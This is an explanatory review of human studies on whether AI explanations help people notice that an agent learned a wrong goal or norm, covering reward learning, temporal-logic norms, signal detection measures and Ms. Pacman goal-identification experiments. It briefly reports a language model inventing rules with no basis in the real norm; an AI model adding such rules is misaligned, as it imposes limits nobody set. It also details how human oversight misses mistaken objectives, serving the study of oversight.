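# Do explanations help people notice that an AI agent has learned the wrong goal or norm? Evidence from human studies

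## How agents come to hold mistaken goals and norms, and how they explain them

People can teach an AI agent, meaning a program or robot that chooses its own actions, by showing it what to do or by telling it which of its attempts they prefer. That saves them from writing down everything they want, which is hard to do well. But the agent then has to infer goals and rules of conduct from a limited set of examples, and it can infer the wrong ones. One proposed safeguard is to have the agent explain itself, so that a person can spot and correct the mistake. This only works if explanations help people spot mistakes, which researchers have tested in experiments with human participants. An explanation here is any information about why an agent acts as it does.

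### Reward functions and demonstrations

Many of the agents in these experiments act on a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. The agent acts to make the total as large as it can. A common form is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is some measurable aspect of the situation, such as the tilt of a cup. With three features it looks like this:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃

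Each φ (phi) is the value of a feature and each w is its weight. A weight's sign determines whether more of the feature is good or bad, and its size determines how much the feature counts. A path's score is the sum of R over all its steps. Human wishes are rarely this simple. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses a weighted sum partly because it keeps the computation manageable and people can read it.

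Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this example and tests a remedy with a real arm, but the numbers here are invented. Three features describe each path: the number of steps, the number of steps in which the cup tilts, and the number in which the cup is within 20 cm of the laptop. The person's wishes correspond to weights of −1, −5 and −3, so a step near the laptop is bad but a step with a tilted cup is worse.

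The robot has to infer these weights from a few paths that the person demonstrated. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. In outline, the robot guesses some weights, computes which paths would score best under them, and compares the feature totals of those paths with the totals in the demonstrations. If the person almost never tilted the cup and the computed paths tilt it often, the robot raises the penalty on tilting. It repeats this process until the totals match.

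Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that matching totals is enough to copy the behaviour but leaves more than one possible set of weights, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, according to *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), because every path is then equally good. So the learner needs a further assumption about the person. A common one is that the probability of a person choosing a path is proportional to the exponential of its score, which makes better paths more likely but bad ones still possible.

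Now the trouble starts. While demonstrating, the person concentrated on keeping the cup level, and the paths passed the laptop at varying distances. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature an attention level β (beta) alongside its weight:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + β₃w₃φ₃)

For the laptop, only the product β₃w₃ affects the demonstrations. It is zero if the person does not care about the laptop (w₃ = 0) or cares a good deal but was not attending to it (β₃ = 0). The two cases therefore produce exactly the same demonstrations, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not distinguish them. Standard methods assume that the person attended evenly to everything, so they treat the scatter in distance as indifference and learn a weight of about zero for the laptop.

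Here is what follows for two paths that both keep the cup level:

| Path | Steps | Steps with cup tilted | Steps near laptop | Score with intended weights (−1, −5, −3) | Score with learned weights (−1, −5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 0 | 3 | −15 | −6 |
| Detour | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 | −9 |

With the intended weights, the detour scores higher than the direct path (−9 against −15). With the learned weights, the direct path scores higher (−6 against −9), so the robot keeps the coffee level but carries it past the keyboard. A person who attended to everything would favour the detour by odds of about 400 to 1 (e⁶). A person who forgot the laptop would favour the direct path by about 20 to 1 (e³), and so would a person who had no objection to coffee near laptops. The robot therefore could not tell from a choice of the direct path whether the person had forgotten the laptop or didn't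 mind the coffee being near it.

If someone moves the laptop to a far corner, the robot takes the direct path under either set of weights, so its behaviour doesn't show the error. This is a large part of the case for asking for explanations, since someone who watches the robot do well with one table layout may learn nothing about how it will do with another.

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and give weight to something that does not matter. *Asking Smarter Questions*, the follow-up by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), separates features that a person taught well from those taught poorly and those irrelevant to the task, such as an apple on the table. Any weight the learner gives the apple reflects a coincidence in the demonstrations. If none of the demonstrated paths happened to go where the apple was, the robot may learn to avoid apples.

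### What makes an objective mistaken

It is hard to define a mistaken objective by comparing its weights with the person's true weights, because people do not think in weights and different weights can lead to identical behaviour. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) instead uses a definition based on what the person expects to happen. It represents an expectation as a set of situations and a limit on how often the agent should be in them. For example, "never within 20 cm of the laptop" becomes a limit of zero on the situations where the agent is that close. A reward function is misspecified if at least one of the behaviours that are optimal under it breaks at least one of the person's expectations.

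The definition was written for rewards that a person specifies, but it also applies to learned ones. An objective is mistaken if pursuing it leads to behaviour the person did not want, whether somebody wrote it badly or the agent learned it badly. Whether an objective is mistaken also depends on the setting. For example, the robot's learned weights are fine on an empty table but mistaken when the laptop is in the way.

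Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a toy problem in which an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor is mistaken about which is which. No reward function can both look right to the supervisor and send the agent to the safe state, so there is no single "true" reward for the agent to recover. A person who is wrong about the world can therefore reject a good objective and approve a bad one, even when the agent explains its objective accurately.

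Written and learned objectives go wrong for different reasons. A person who writes a reward may have false beliefs about the setting, as with the switches, or may fail to foresee what an agent would do to maximise it. People also leave out things they think impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table, and make coding errors. When an agent learns its objective from a person, that person may understand the task perfectly and still convey it badly, because their attention lapsed, the feature was physically hard to demonstrate, or the practice sessions never included an obstacle at the edge of the table.

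This difference affects how easily people can detect a mistake. Someone who writes a reward can at least reread it. Because nobody wrote the zero on the laptop, the person who gave the demonstrations may not know it exists until the robot shows it in some way.

### Norms, and how to write one down

Some things people want from an agent don't fit well into a weighted sum. With the intended weights, three steps near the laptop subtract 9 points. If the only detour took 16 steps, the direct path would score −15 and the detour −16, so the robot would pass the laptop even though it had learned the person's weights exactly. Someone who wants the coffee kept away from the laptop however long the delay has a norm in mind, which is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do.

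Norms usually belong to a group. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by visible sanctions. An agent can physically break a norm, but others will object. In the experiments in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), people's judgements were consistent with the idea that norms are constraints shared by everyone in a setting, while preferences belong to individuals. A learner that watches only one person has little basis for telling a norm from a preference.

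Researchers often write norms in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time. Two of its operators are enough for most of what follows. G means "always", at this moment and every later one, and F means "eventually", at this moment or some later one. The other symbols are ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, use a robot that goes shopping for its owner. Its goal is

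F(leftStore ∧ holding)

or "eventually, be out of the store and holding the item". Its norm against shoplifting is

G¬(leftStore ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought)

or "always, it is not the case that you have left the store holding an item you have not bought". The norm ranks above the goal, and in this system no number of lower-ranked goals can outweigh a higher-ranked norm. A robot without enough money therefore leaves empty-handed. In the same notation, the person with the coffee wants F(delivered) and G¬(nearLaptop).

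A precise written statement like this, of what behaviour is allowed or required, is called a specification. Software can often check whether the agent obeys it. Checking whether the specification captures what people wanted is called validation, and it needs a person's judgement.

### How a learned norm goes wrong

An agent can learn a norm from behaviour much as it learns weights, by searching for a formula that fits the examples, but again too many formulas fit. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, describe the two extremes for a learner that sees only acceptable behaviour. The formula "true", which forbids nothing, fits every example. So does a formula that permits only the runs in the data. Their method looks for the most restrictive formula below a set size. This is a sensible compromise, but it isn't guaranteed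 to find the rule people had in mind.

A learned norm is too broad when it forbids conduct that people accept. The coffee robot might learn to keep the cup 20 cm away from every object on the table, and then be unable to set it down beside a plate. An early study, *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), reports the most extreme case. It tried two scoring methods in a two-state toy world, and with one of them most runs returned "always false", a rule that no behaviour can satisfy.

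A norm is too narrow when it fails to prohibit conduct that people reject. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) gives an example with a delivery robot and a simulated user. The user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no second pickup in between. The learner has seen one acceptable run, a pickup and then a delivery, and one unacceptable run in which both happen at once. The rule "after every pickup there is eventually a delivery at some later step" is consistent with both examples, but it also permits two pickups followed by a single delivery. The learner has no evidence against this rule until it asks about such a run and the user rejects it.

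Agents can also mistake an accidental pattern for a norm. Simulated agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024) learned a nonexistent ban on moving whenever dirt made up more than 55% of the river. Other agents cleaned the river regularly, so it was rarely that dirty, and the learner inferred that the community was following a rule against moving in those conditions. Current language models make a similar mistake. In Li and colleagues' tests, 43% of the rules that Claude Opus 5 stated were additions with no basis in the real norm.

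### What an explanation can look like

What counts as an explanation differs quite a bit between studies in this area. For the coffee robot that learned a zero for the laptop, the main forms would be roughly as follows.

- A plain statement of weights lists the features and how much each one counts: "steps −1, tilted cup −5, near laptop 0".
- Sample behaviour shows the person one or more paths that the agent rates highly, so the arm carries a cup past the laptop and the person draws the conclusion.
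- A saliency map shades the parts of the agent's input, often a camera image, that most affected its choice; the cup would be bright and the laptop dark.
- A contrastive explanation compares the chosen plan with alternatives and sets out what each would gain and lose: "The detour keeps the cup equally level but takes nine steps instead of six."
- A rule summary is a short list of rules offered as a description of what the agent has learned: "Always keep the cup upright. Eventually reach the far side of the table."
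- A justification defends an action by citing the norms it serves or the worse violations it avoids: "I took the short path because I must deliver drinks promptly."

Only the statement of weights describes the error explicitly, and only if the laptop is on the list of features. The contrastive explanation, the rule summary and the justification are all true of this robot, assuming it has a norm of promptness, but none of them mentions the laptop. A person given one of these has to notice that omission to catch the mistake. The justification may even make this harder, because promptness is a good reason.

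The plain statement also has weaknesses. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) point out that a long list of features may be more than a person can hold in mind at once, and that the features of some learned systems mean nothing to people. Someone can also understand every weight without being able to predict what the agent will do. For example, they have to work out that "0" means coffee next to the keyboard. One response is to show fewer features. Another is to show behaviour, ideally in the situations where a wrong action would lose the agent the most reward. Both leave things out, possibly including the mistake.

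An explanation may also be wrong about what drives the agent, but most experiments on explanations as a safeguard use accurate ones. Merker and colleagues, for example, always named the feature that the demonstrations had neglected.

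## What a study must measure to show that an explanation helps

The argument that explanations work as a safeguard depends on five premises, and it fails if any of them is false. The table lists the premises as they apply to the coffee robot that learned a weight of zero for the laptop.

| Premise | How it could fail | What a study can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation states the agent's real objective | The list of weights leaves out the laptop | Fidelity, meaning how well the explanation matches the agent's actual weights or choices (this needs no participants) |
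| The reader understands it | She takes "near laptop 0" to mean that the robot spends no time near the laptop | Whether she can name and rank the features that matter to the robot, or pick its goal from a list |
| She works out what behaviour follows | She understands the zero but still expects the detour | Whether she can predict the robot's path on a new table |
| She compares that behaviour with what she wants | She predicts the direct path and thinks no more about it | Whether she calls mistaken robots mistaken and sound ones sound |
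| She acts on any difference | She notices, but lets the robot carry on or changes the wrong weight | Whether she stops or corrects the robot, and what it does afterwards |

Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of whether people understand a reward function. In one, participants describe in their own words how the robot decides, and in another, they choose features from a list and weight them. The score on both is the number of features and rankings that the participant's answer shares with the robot's objective, divided by the number that appear in either. The coffee robot's objective has two features, steps and tilt, and one ranking, tilt above steps. A participant who adds the laptop and ranks it between tilt and steps has six items, including all three of the robot's, so she scores 0.5.

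The other two tests concern behaviour. In one, participants pick the best of several paths by the robot's standards. In the other, they demonstrate the best path themselves. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot avoids laptops would demonstrate the detour, which scores 3 points lower than the direct path under the robot's learned weights.

In all four tests, the correct answer is whatever the robot's objective implies, so a participant could get full marks without considering whether she wants coffee near a laptop. To find out whether people notice a wrong objective, a study must have them judge whether the objective is right.

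### Detection, false alarms and bias

Suppose a study shows people several robots, some with mistaken objectives and some with sound ones, and asks whether each robot's objective is mistaken. The detection rate is the share of mistaken objectives that people call mistaken, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound objectives that they call mistaken. The study must measure both, because someone who calls every objective mistaken has a detection rate of 100%.

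Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements from noisy evidence, combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that each robot seems wrong to the person to some degree, and that she objects when this impression passes a threshold. Her impressions of sound robots form one bell curve, and those of mistaken robots form another, further towards "wrong". Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the curves. Response bias (c) is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them.

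d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell mistaken robots from sound ones, and a positive c means that she leans towards approval. The tendency to judge rules or plans sound whether or not they are is called affirmation bias.

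In a made-up example, two groups each judge 100 coffee robots, 20 of which are mistaken. Group A reads a list of weights for each robot, and Group B reads a justification.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken robots called mistaken | 16 of 20 (80%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Sound robots called mistaken | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 0.68 |
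| Response bias (c) | 0 | 1.62 |

A study that reported only accuracy would show no difference between the two explanations. But Group B approved 96 of the robots, including 18 of the 20 mistaken ones, and was mostly right because most of the robots were sound. Group A caught 16 of the mistaken robots, eight times as many as Group B, but it also objected to 14 more of the sound ones.

A study must also choose the chance level carefully, which is the score someone would get without using any evidence. Tossing a coin for each robot would give 50%, but approving every robot without checking would give 80%, which is as good as either group's score. If the numbers of mistaken and sound robots were equal, both strategies would give 50%.

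If mistakes are rare and objections do a lot of harm, it is sensible to lean towards approval and object only on strong evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people checking AI-assisted work, gives a formula for the best threshold. It multiplies the odds that a case is sound by the stakes in a sound case relative to those in a mistaken one. In the example, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. If a missed mistake matters four times as much as a needless objection, the threshold is 1, and the person should lean neither way, as Group A did. If the two errors matter equally, the threshold is 4, and she should object only when the evidence is at least four times as likely to come from a mistaken robot as from a sound one.

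A biased group can still discriminate better than a less biased one. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory* compares two methods that are both 80% accurate. The first has the same rates as Group A. The second has a detection rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 38%, so it is strongly biased towards "yes" (c = −0.87), but its d′ of 2.36 is higher than the first method's.

If a group approves every robot, d′ can't be calculated directly, because z(0%) is minus infinity. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also recommends, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With 20 mistaken and 80 sound robots, this would give the group a d′ of about 0.5, although it detected nothing. With equal numbers of mistaken and sound robots, it would give 0, which is another reason to balance the cases.

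Explanations may change bias without changing sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there (bias, c, was 0.19 lower than for people working alone), and those who also saw an explanation needed less still (0.34 lower). A "hit" in this study meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so the result isn't evidence that explanations make people miss mistakes, but it is a good reason to report bias as well as accuracy.

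A study should also measure calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If people are well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts they give with 90% confidence are correct. A study can measure this by asking for a confidence rating with every verdict, but it should also check calibration separately for the mistaken robots. If Group B had been 80% confident about every robot, it would have looked perfectly calibrated overall, although it was right about only 10% of the mistaken ones.

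### Mistaken agents and a group without explanations

If every agent in a study has learned the right goal and norms, the study can't measure a detection rate because there are no errors to detect. A participant who approves every agent would be right every time, so an explanation that only made people agree with the agent would appear to work perfectly.

A study also needs a group that sees everything except the explanation, and it must assign people to groups at random. Some people will spot a mistake just by watching the robot, and those cases shouldn't be attributed to the explanation. Letting participants ask for an explanation when they want one can't replace random assignment, because the people who ask may be more careful, or more confused, than those who don't. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), for example, included a group without explanations and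 recorded both correctness and confidence.

In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà put a robot in the entrance hall of a university building, where it tried to get people to talk to it. They then asked 92 people to predict what it would do in a similar scene with one more person present. About a third of them saw only a description of the robot's last decision, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me". Another third also saw the reason, for example that Person A was looking at the robot. The rest saw the reason and a statement of what the robot would have done otherwise. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1, so guessing among the three answers other than "I don't know" would average −0.33. The average score was 0.06 for the group that saw only the description, 0.23 for the group that also saw the reason, and 0.03 for the group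 that saw the reason and what the robot would have done otherwise.

The description-only group let Love and colleagues see that people given the longer explanation did no better than people given none. Without that group, the study could have shown only that the shorter explanation beat the longer one. The benefit of the shorter explanation is less certain than they suggest. It is statistically significant in their regression, but the gap of 0.17 between the averages is smaller than its standard error, which works out at about 0.23.

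### Studies that assume the robot is right

Much of the evidence on explaining robots' plans cannot show whether people catch mistakes, because the explanations were meant to persuade people that the robot was right. One line of work treats explanation as model reconciliation. A good plan can look bad to a person whose model of the world differs from the robot's, so the robot corrects the person's model until the plan looks good.

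Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested this with a simulated search of a building after a disaster. A robot inside knows where the rubble is, but the commander outside has an old map. The robot can send her every difference between the maps, the smallest set of differences that makes its plan the best one on her map too, or just the differences that affect the actions in its plan. The last option is guaranteed to show that the plan will work, but may not show that it is the best.

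In one study, 22 people played the robot and annotated the commander's map. Those with no limit on length mostly listed every difference, while those asked to be brief mostly gave the smallest sufficient set. In another, 27 people played the commander on 12 maps and judged whether each plan was the best available or only workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation. Players who asked for explanations were usually right, even on maps where the explanation showed only that the plan would work. Most found the explanations helpful, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

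So people can understand a set of map corrections and use them to judge how good a plan is. But the commander and the robot shared the same aim throughout, an efficient route to the goal, and the robot's map was always accurate. The researchers warned players of a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan that could not work, but included no such plan. The study also had no group without explanations. The players' growing trust was justified in this game, but they might have trusted a robot with a wrong map just as much. Model reconciliation suits cases like the problem with the two switches, where the mistake is the supervisor's.

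*Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes) applies a similar idea to goals. Its system, RARE (Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation), treats a person's poor move as a sign that she is missing part of the reward function. It simulates players that are each missing different parts and finds the one whose moves best match hers. It then tells her the one missing part that would improve her result most. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the roles reversed, since the robot infers the person's mistaken objective and corrects it. The robot must already have the true reward function to do this.

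In the experiment, 26 people each filled a six-by-six grid with coloured blocks alongside a robot arm. No colour could appear twice in the same row or touch itself, even diagonally. If a participant chose a block that would make the puzzle impossible to finish, the robot warned her before she placed it. In one condition it said only that the game would fail, and in the other it also named the rule that would be broken. Participants still made the puzzle impossible to finish in 8 of 10 games with the bare warning and 2 of 10 with the reason. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time, although the researchers had not anticipated this result when they designed the study. The remaining participants never chose such a block and so heard no warning, which means they are not a randomly chosen comparison group.

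The RARE study is decent evidence that people heed a correct warning more often when it comes with a reason. Several participants who got the warning without a reason wrote that they had not trusted it. One who got reasons wrote that the robot was easy to trust because it explained "why my move was not right even though it was the right move". The robot knew the rules, so trusting it was wise. If it had learned the wrong rules, trusting it in the same way would have been overreliance, which means accepting an agent's output or advice when it is wrong.

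### Ratings and performance

Tabrez and colleagues also asked participants to rate the robot. Those who heard reasons rated it as more helpful than those who heard only warnings did, but the two groups' ratings of its intelligence did not differ significantly, even though the groups played very differently. Ratings of understanding, satisfaction or trust measure what people think of an explanation. In the invented example, Group B might well be more satisfied because it found so few problems.

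*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that such ratings are not enough. Research on explaining reinforcement learning agents, which are trained through reward, often involves no human participants. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) found user studies in only 55 of 238 papers (23%). For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) counted human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%). The search covered only titles and abstracts, so the true share is probably higher, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. Many of these evaluations simply asked people whether they thought the method was explainable.

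Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring performance instead, and illustrate this with a small game in which a soldier protects villagers from skeletons. Participants can predict the soldier's next action, pick its overall goal from a list, say what it is trying to do over the next few moves, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. Researchers can also record how long each answer takes, although this is a noisy measure. Gyevnar and Towers advise including a group that gets no explanations. They would also keep the ratings, to check whether participants' confidence matches their performance.

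Asking people to predict one action is a weak test, because the action may be easy to guess and reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds. Asking them to pick the agent's goal from a list is closer to what a safeguard needs, but an explanation that states the goal gives the answer away. Gyevnar and Towers note that this restricts which explanations researchers can use. A safeguard ought to reveal the goal, though, so if an explanation states that the robot ignores laptops, the useful test is whether people object.

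## Telling which goal an agent is pursuing

In a goal identification task, people see an explanation of an agent's behaviour and say which goal (reward function) the agent is pursuing, usually by picking from a list. This is more demanding than predicting the agent's next action, but people don't have to judge whether the goal is a good one. Testing whether they notice that a goal differs from their own takes other experiments. But if they can't tell what the goal is, they have little chance of objecting to it for the right reason.

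### Four ways to explain a Ms. Pacman agent

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested this with agents that play the video game Ms. Pacman. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) The player moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained a separate agent for each of four goals:

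- Eat Dots gives the agent +1 for each dot.
- Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts gives it +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive gives it +0.5 for every time step it stays alive.
- Lose a Life gives it −0.5 for every time step it stays alive, so the best it can do is die quickly.

The participants were 100 people recruited online. Each question showed a moment in the game and an explanation of one agent's decision, and participants picked that agent's goal from the four possible goals. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would get 25% right on average.

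| Explanation | What it displays | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | What the agent did after a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 60.3% of 58 answers |
| Reward forecast | A chart and a written summary of the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% of 31 answers |
| Action description | A sentence giving the agent's next action | 28.7% | 20.8% of 48 answers |
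| Saliency map | The game image, with the parts that most affect the next action highlighted | 22.5% | 24.4% of 45 answers |

Only the video clearly worked for all four goals. If everyone guessed, a survey of this size would usually give a score between 21% and 29%, and the scores for the action description and the saliency map both fall in that range. About 5 people in 100 would get at least three of their four questions right by guessing. Five people did so with the saliency map, 8 with the action description, 9 with the forecast, and 44 with the video.

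The video and the forecast concern the agent's future, while the other two explanations concern only its next action. One action is compatible with several goals, since moving left might take Ms. Pacman towards a dot, away from a ghost or into one. Highlighting a ghost on a saliency map doesn't distinguish these goals either, because the ghost matters whether the agent is fleeing it, hunting it or trying to die. For each of the four agents, the most common answer among people who saw a saliency map was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the neural network associate different features with each goal.

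To make the video, the system searches the agent's training for a moment that resembles the current one and plays what the agent did next. The forecast requires changing the agent, because agents of this type normally estimate an action's total future reward as a single number, which doesn't show when the rewards will come. Towers's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, describes how to train an agent to estimate the reward at each future step separately. A language model then summarises these estimates in words. In one example from its instructions, the sequence 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 becomes "The agent expects a reward of 4 in 5 timesteps". From this, people learn how much reward the agent expects and when, but they still have to work out which goal would produce that pattern.

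People watching the video also confused goals that led to similar play. Of the 100 answers about the Eat Dots agent, 41 were right and 46 were Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts. The agents sometimes played badly, which probably made their goals harder to identify. Some participants wrote that the explanations or the task confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions.

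Every group in this study received an explanation, so there was no baseline group for comparison. This matters little for the still images of the game, because the researchers used each of 20 moments with all four agents. People couldn't infer the goal from the moment alone, so 25% is a fair estimate of what they would score without help. The missing baseline matters more for the video, which is essentially footage of the agent playing. People who watched each agent play for a minute might have done as well, or better.

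Participants were also poor at judging when they were right. Across all four explanations, they gave 182 "very confident" answers, of which 67 (37%) were correct, compared with 35% of all answers. With the action description, very confident answers were correct less often than the rest. Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation were no better a guide to accuracy. On a five-point scale, they rated the video 3.56 and the action description 3.50, but they rated the forecast lowest of the four (3.01), although it came second in accuracy.

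### The agent that tries to die

Lose a Life is the closest thing in this study to a mistaken objective, because it is the only goal that no sensible player would have. People who saw the reward forecast correctly identified the agent with this goal 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three agents.

The Lose a Life agent is the only one of the four that forecasts negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus signs alone. To tell the other three apart, they had to think about how often each goal would produce rewards and how large those rewards would be. So most of the forecast's advantage over guessing comes from a clue that depends on how the researchers happened to write the reward. If they had given the agent +1 for each life lost, it would probably have learned much the same behaviour, but its forecast would have been positive. Even with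 the minus signs, about half of the participants' answers were wrong.

With the action description, people leaned towards other goals. They chose Survive in 144 of 400 answers and Eat Dots in 111, although each was correct only 100 times, and they chose Lose a Life 86 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die, though they say this needs more research. This tendency would be a serious problem for a safeguard, because agents that learn badly can end up with goals that nobody would choose for them. But the counts only partly support their suspicion, because the goal people chose least often, with 59 answers, was Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts, which is a sensible way to play.

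The lean toward answering "Survive" also makes the action description look better than it was. Given this description, people identified the Survive agent correctly 46.5% of the time, far above chance, but they also answered "Survive" about a third of the time when the agent had one of the other goals. Much of their accuracy on the Survive agent therefore came from response bias. They averaged about 23% on the other three agents.

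Even with the video, participants correctly identified the goal of the agent that was trying to die in only 45 of 100 answers. In 28 answers they said that it was after energy pills and ghosts, and in 21 that it was trying to survive. They were also choosing from four options that included "Lose a Life", whereas someone checking a real agent would have to think of the perverse goal unprompted.

### What earlier studies asked

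Earlier experiments mostly asked people what an agent prioritizes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson et al., 2019) scored how well 124 people understood an agent when given saliency maps, reward bars, both, or neither. Reward bars split the agent's estimate of future reward by source, so one bar might show the reward it expects from eating pills and another the reward it expects from eating ghosts. Neither explanation alone produced a statistically significant improvement over no explanation, but the two together did.

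Reward bars did better in Septon, Huber and colleagues' *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). The study used agents that drove on a motorway (127 participants) and agents that played Pacman (159 participants). Participants saw several moments from each agent's play, chosen either at random or because the agent's decision made the most difference then. Half the groups saw still images with reward bars, and the other half saw short videos without them. Participants then said which of two sources of reward the agent put first, or that it was indifferent.

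People with reward bars scored significantly higher in both games. Choosing the important moments helped only in Pacman, and only without the bars. Here people did better with still images and bars than with video, whereas participants in Towers and colleagues' study did better with video than with the forecast. One likely reason is that the bars name the source of each reward, such as "eating power pills", while the forecast gives only amounts and times.

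Small differences in priority were much harder to spot. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw important moments with bars ranked these correctly 55% of the time, and those who saw random moments with bars did so 44% of the time. The two groups without bars were correct 26% and 18% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. People had even more trouble with the Pacman agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills, and no group identified that preference more than 31% of the time.

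An agent's priorities can differ from the order of its rewards. Another of Septon and colleagues' agents earned 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost. Yet it prioritized them in the reverse order, with ordinary pills first and ghosts last, because the maze is full of pills. The researchers determined each Pacman agent's preferences by observing its estimates and actions over several full games.

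Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023, *GANterfactual-RL*) tested counterfactual images, which are pictures of the game altered in a way meant to show what would have made the agent act differently. If removing a ghost from the picture makes Pacman take the short route to a pill, the ghost was probably why he had taken a longer one. For each of three Pacman agents, participants picked the object they thought mattered most to its strategy. The 30 people who saw no counterfactual images picked correctly for an average of 0.8 agents out of three, compared with 1.65 for the 23 who saw images made with the new method.

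This is good evidence that an explanation can help people see which goal an agent is pursuing, because the study included a group without one. The result is also a little surprising, since only 46% to 59% of the images, depending on the agent, changed the agent's action as intended. An older method, whose images worked in only 20% to 28% of cases, still brought its group's average to 1.18. The people who saw no counterfactual images were significantly more satisfied than those who saw the older kind, even though they understood the agents less well.

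Huber and colleagues then asked the same participants to choose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. The images made no significant difference to these choices. The researchers point out that people also need to know the game well enough to judge which strategy suits the task. For example, people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts. A person can therefore understand what an agent is trying to do and still pick the wrong one.

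Huber and colleagues also compared their scores with those from earlier work. Participants had reached 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps in a 2021 study by Tobias Huber and others, and 60% with Septon and colleagues' reward bars. Huber and colleagues gave the figure for counterfactual images as 50%, although 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. These figures can't be used to rank the explanations because the tasks were too different. Guessing would score 33% in Septon and colleagues' task, which had three possible answers, but at most 20% in the counterfactual study, where people had to pick one object out of five without adding a wrong one. If guessing is set to 0 and a perfect result to 100, the reward bars get 40 and the counterfactual images about 44, which reverses their order. The agents also differed between the studies, so this adjusted comparison is no more reliable than the original.

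### Stating the reward function

Apart from the reward bars, these explanations require people to infer the goal from clues. The obvious alternative is to tell them the reward function. In their 2021 proposal, Sanneman and Shah planned to compare this with sample behaviour, reward bars and two less detailed descriptions of the reward function. A feature subset includes only some of the features, while an abstraction groups features together, as in "careful handling matters more than speed".

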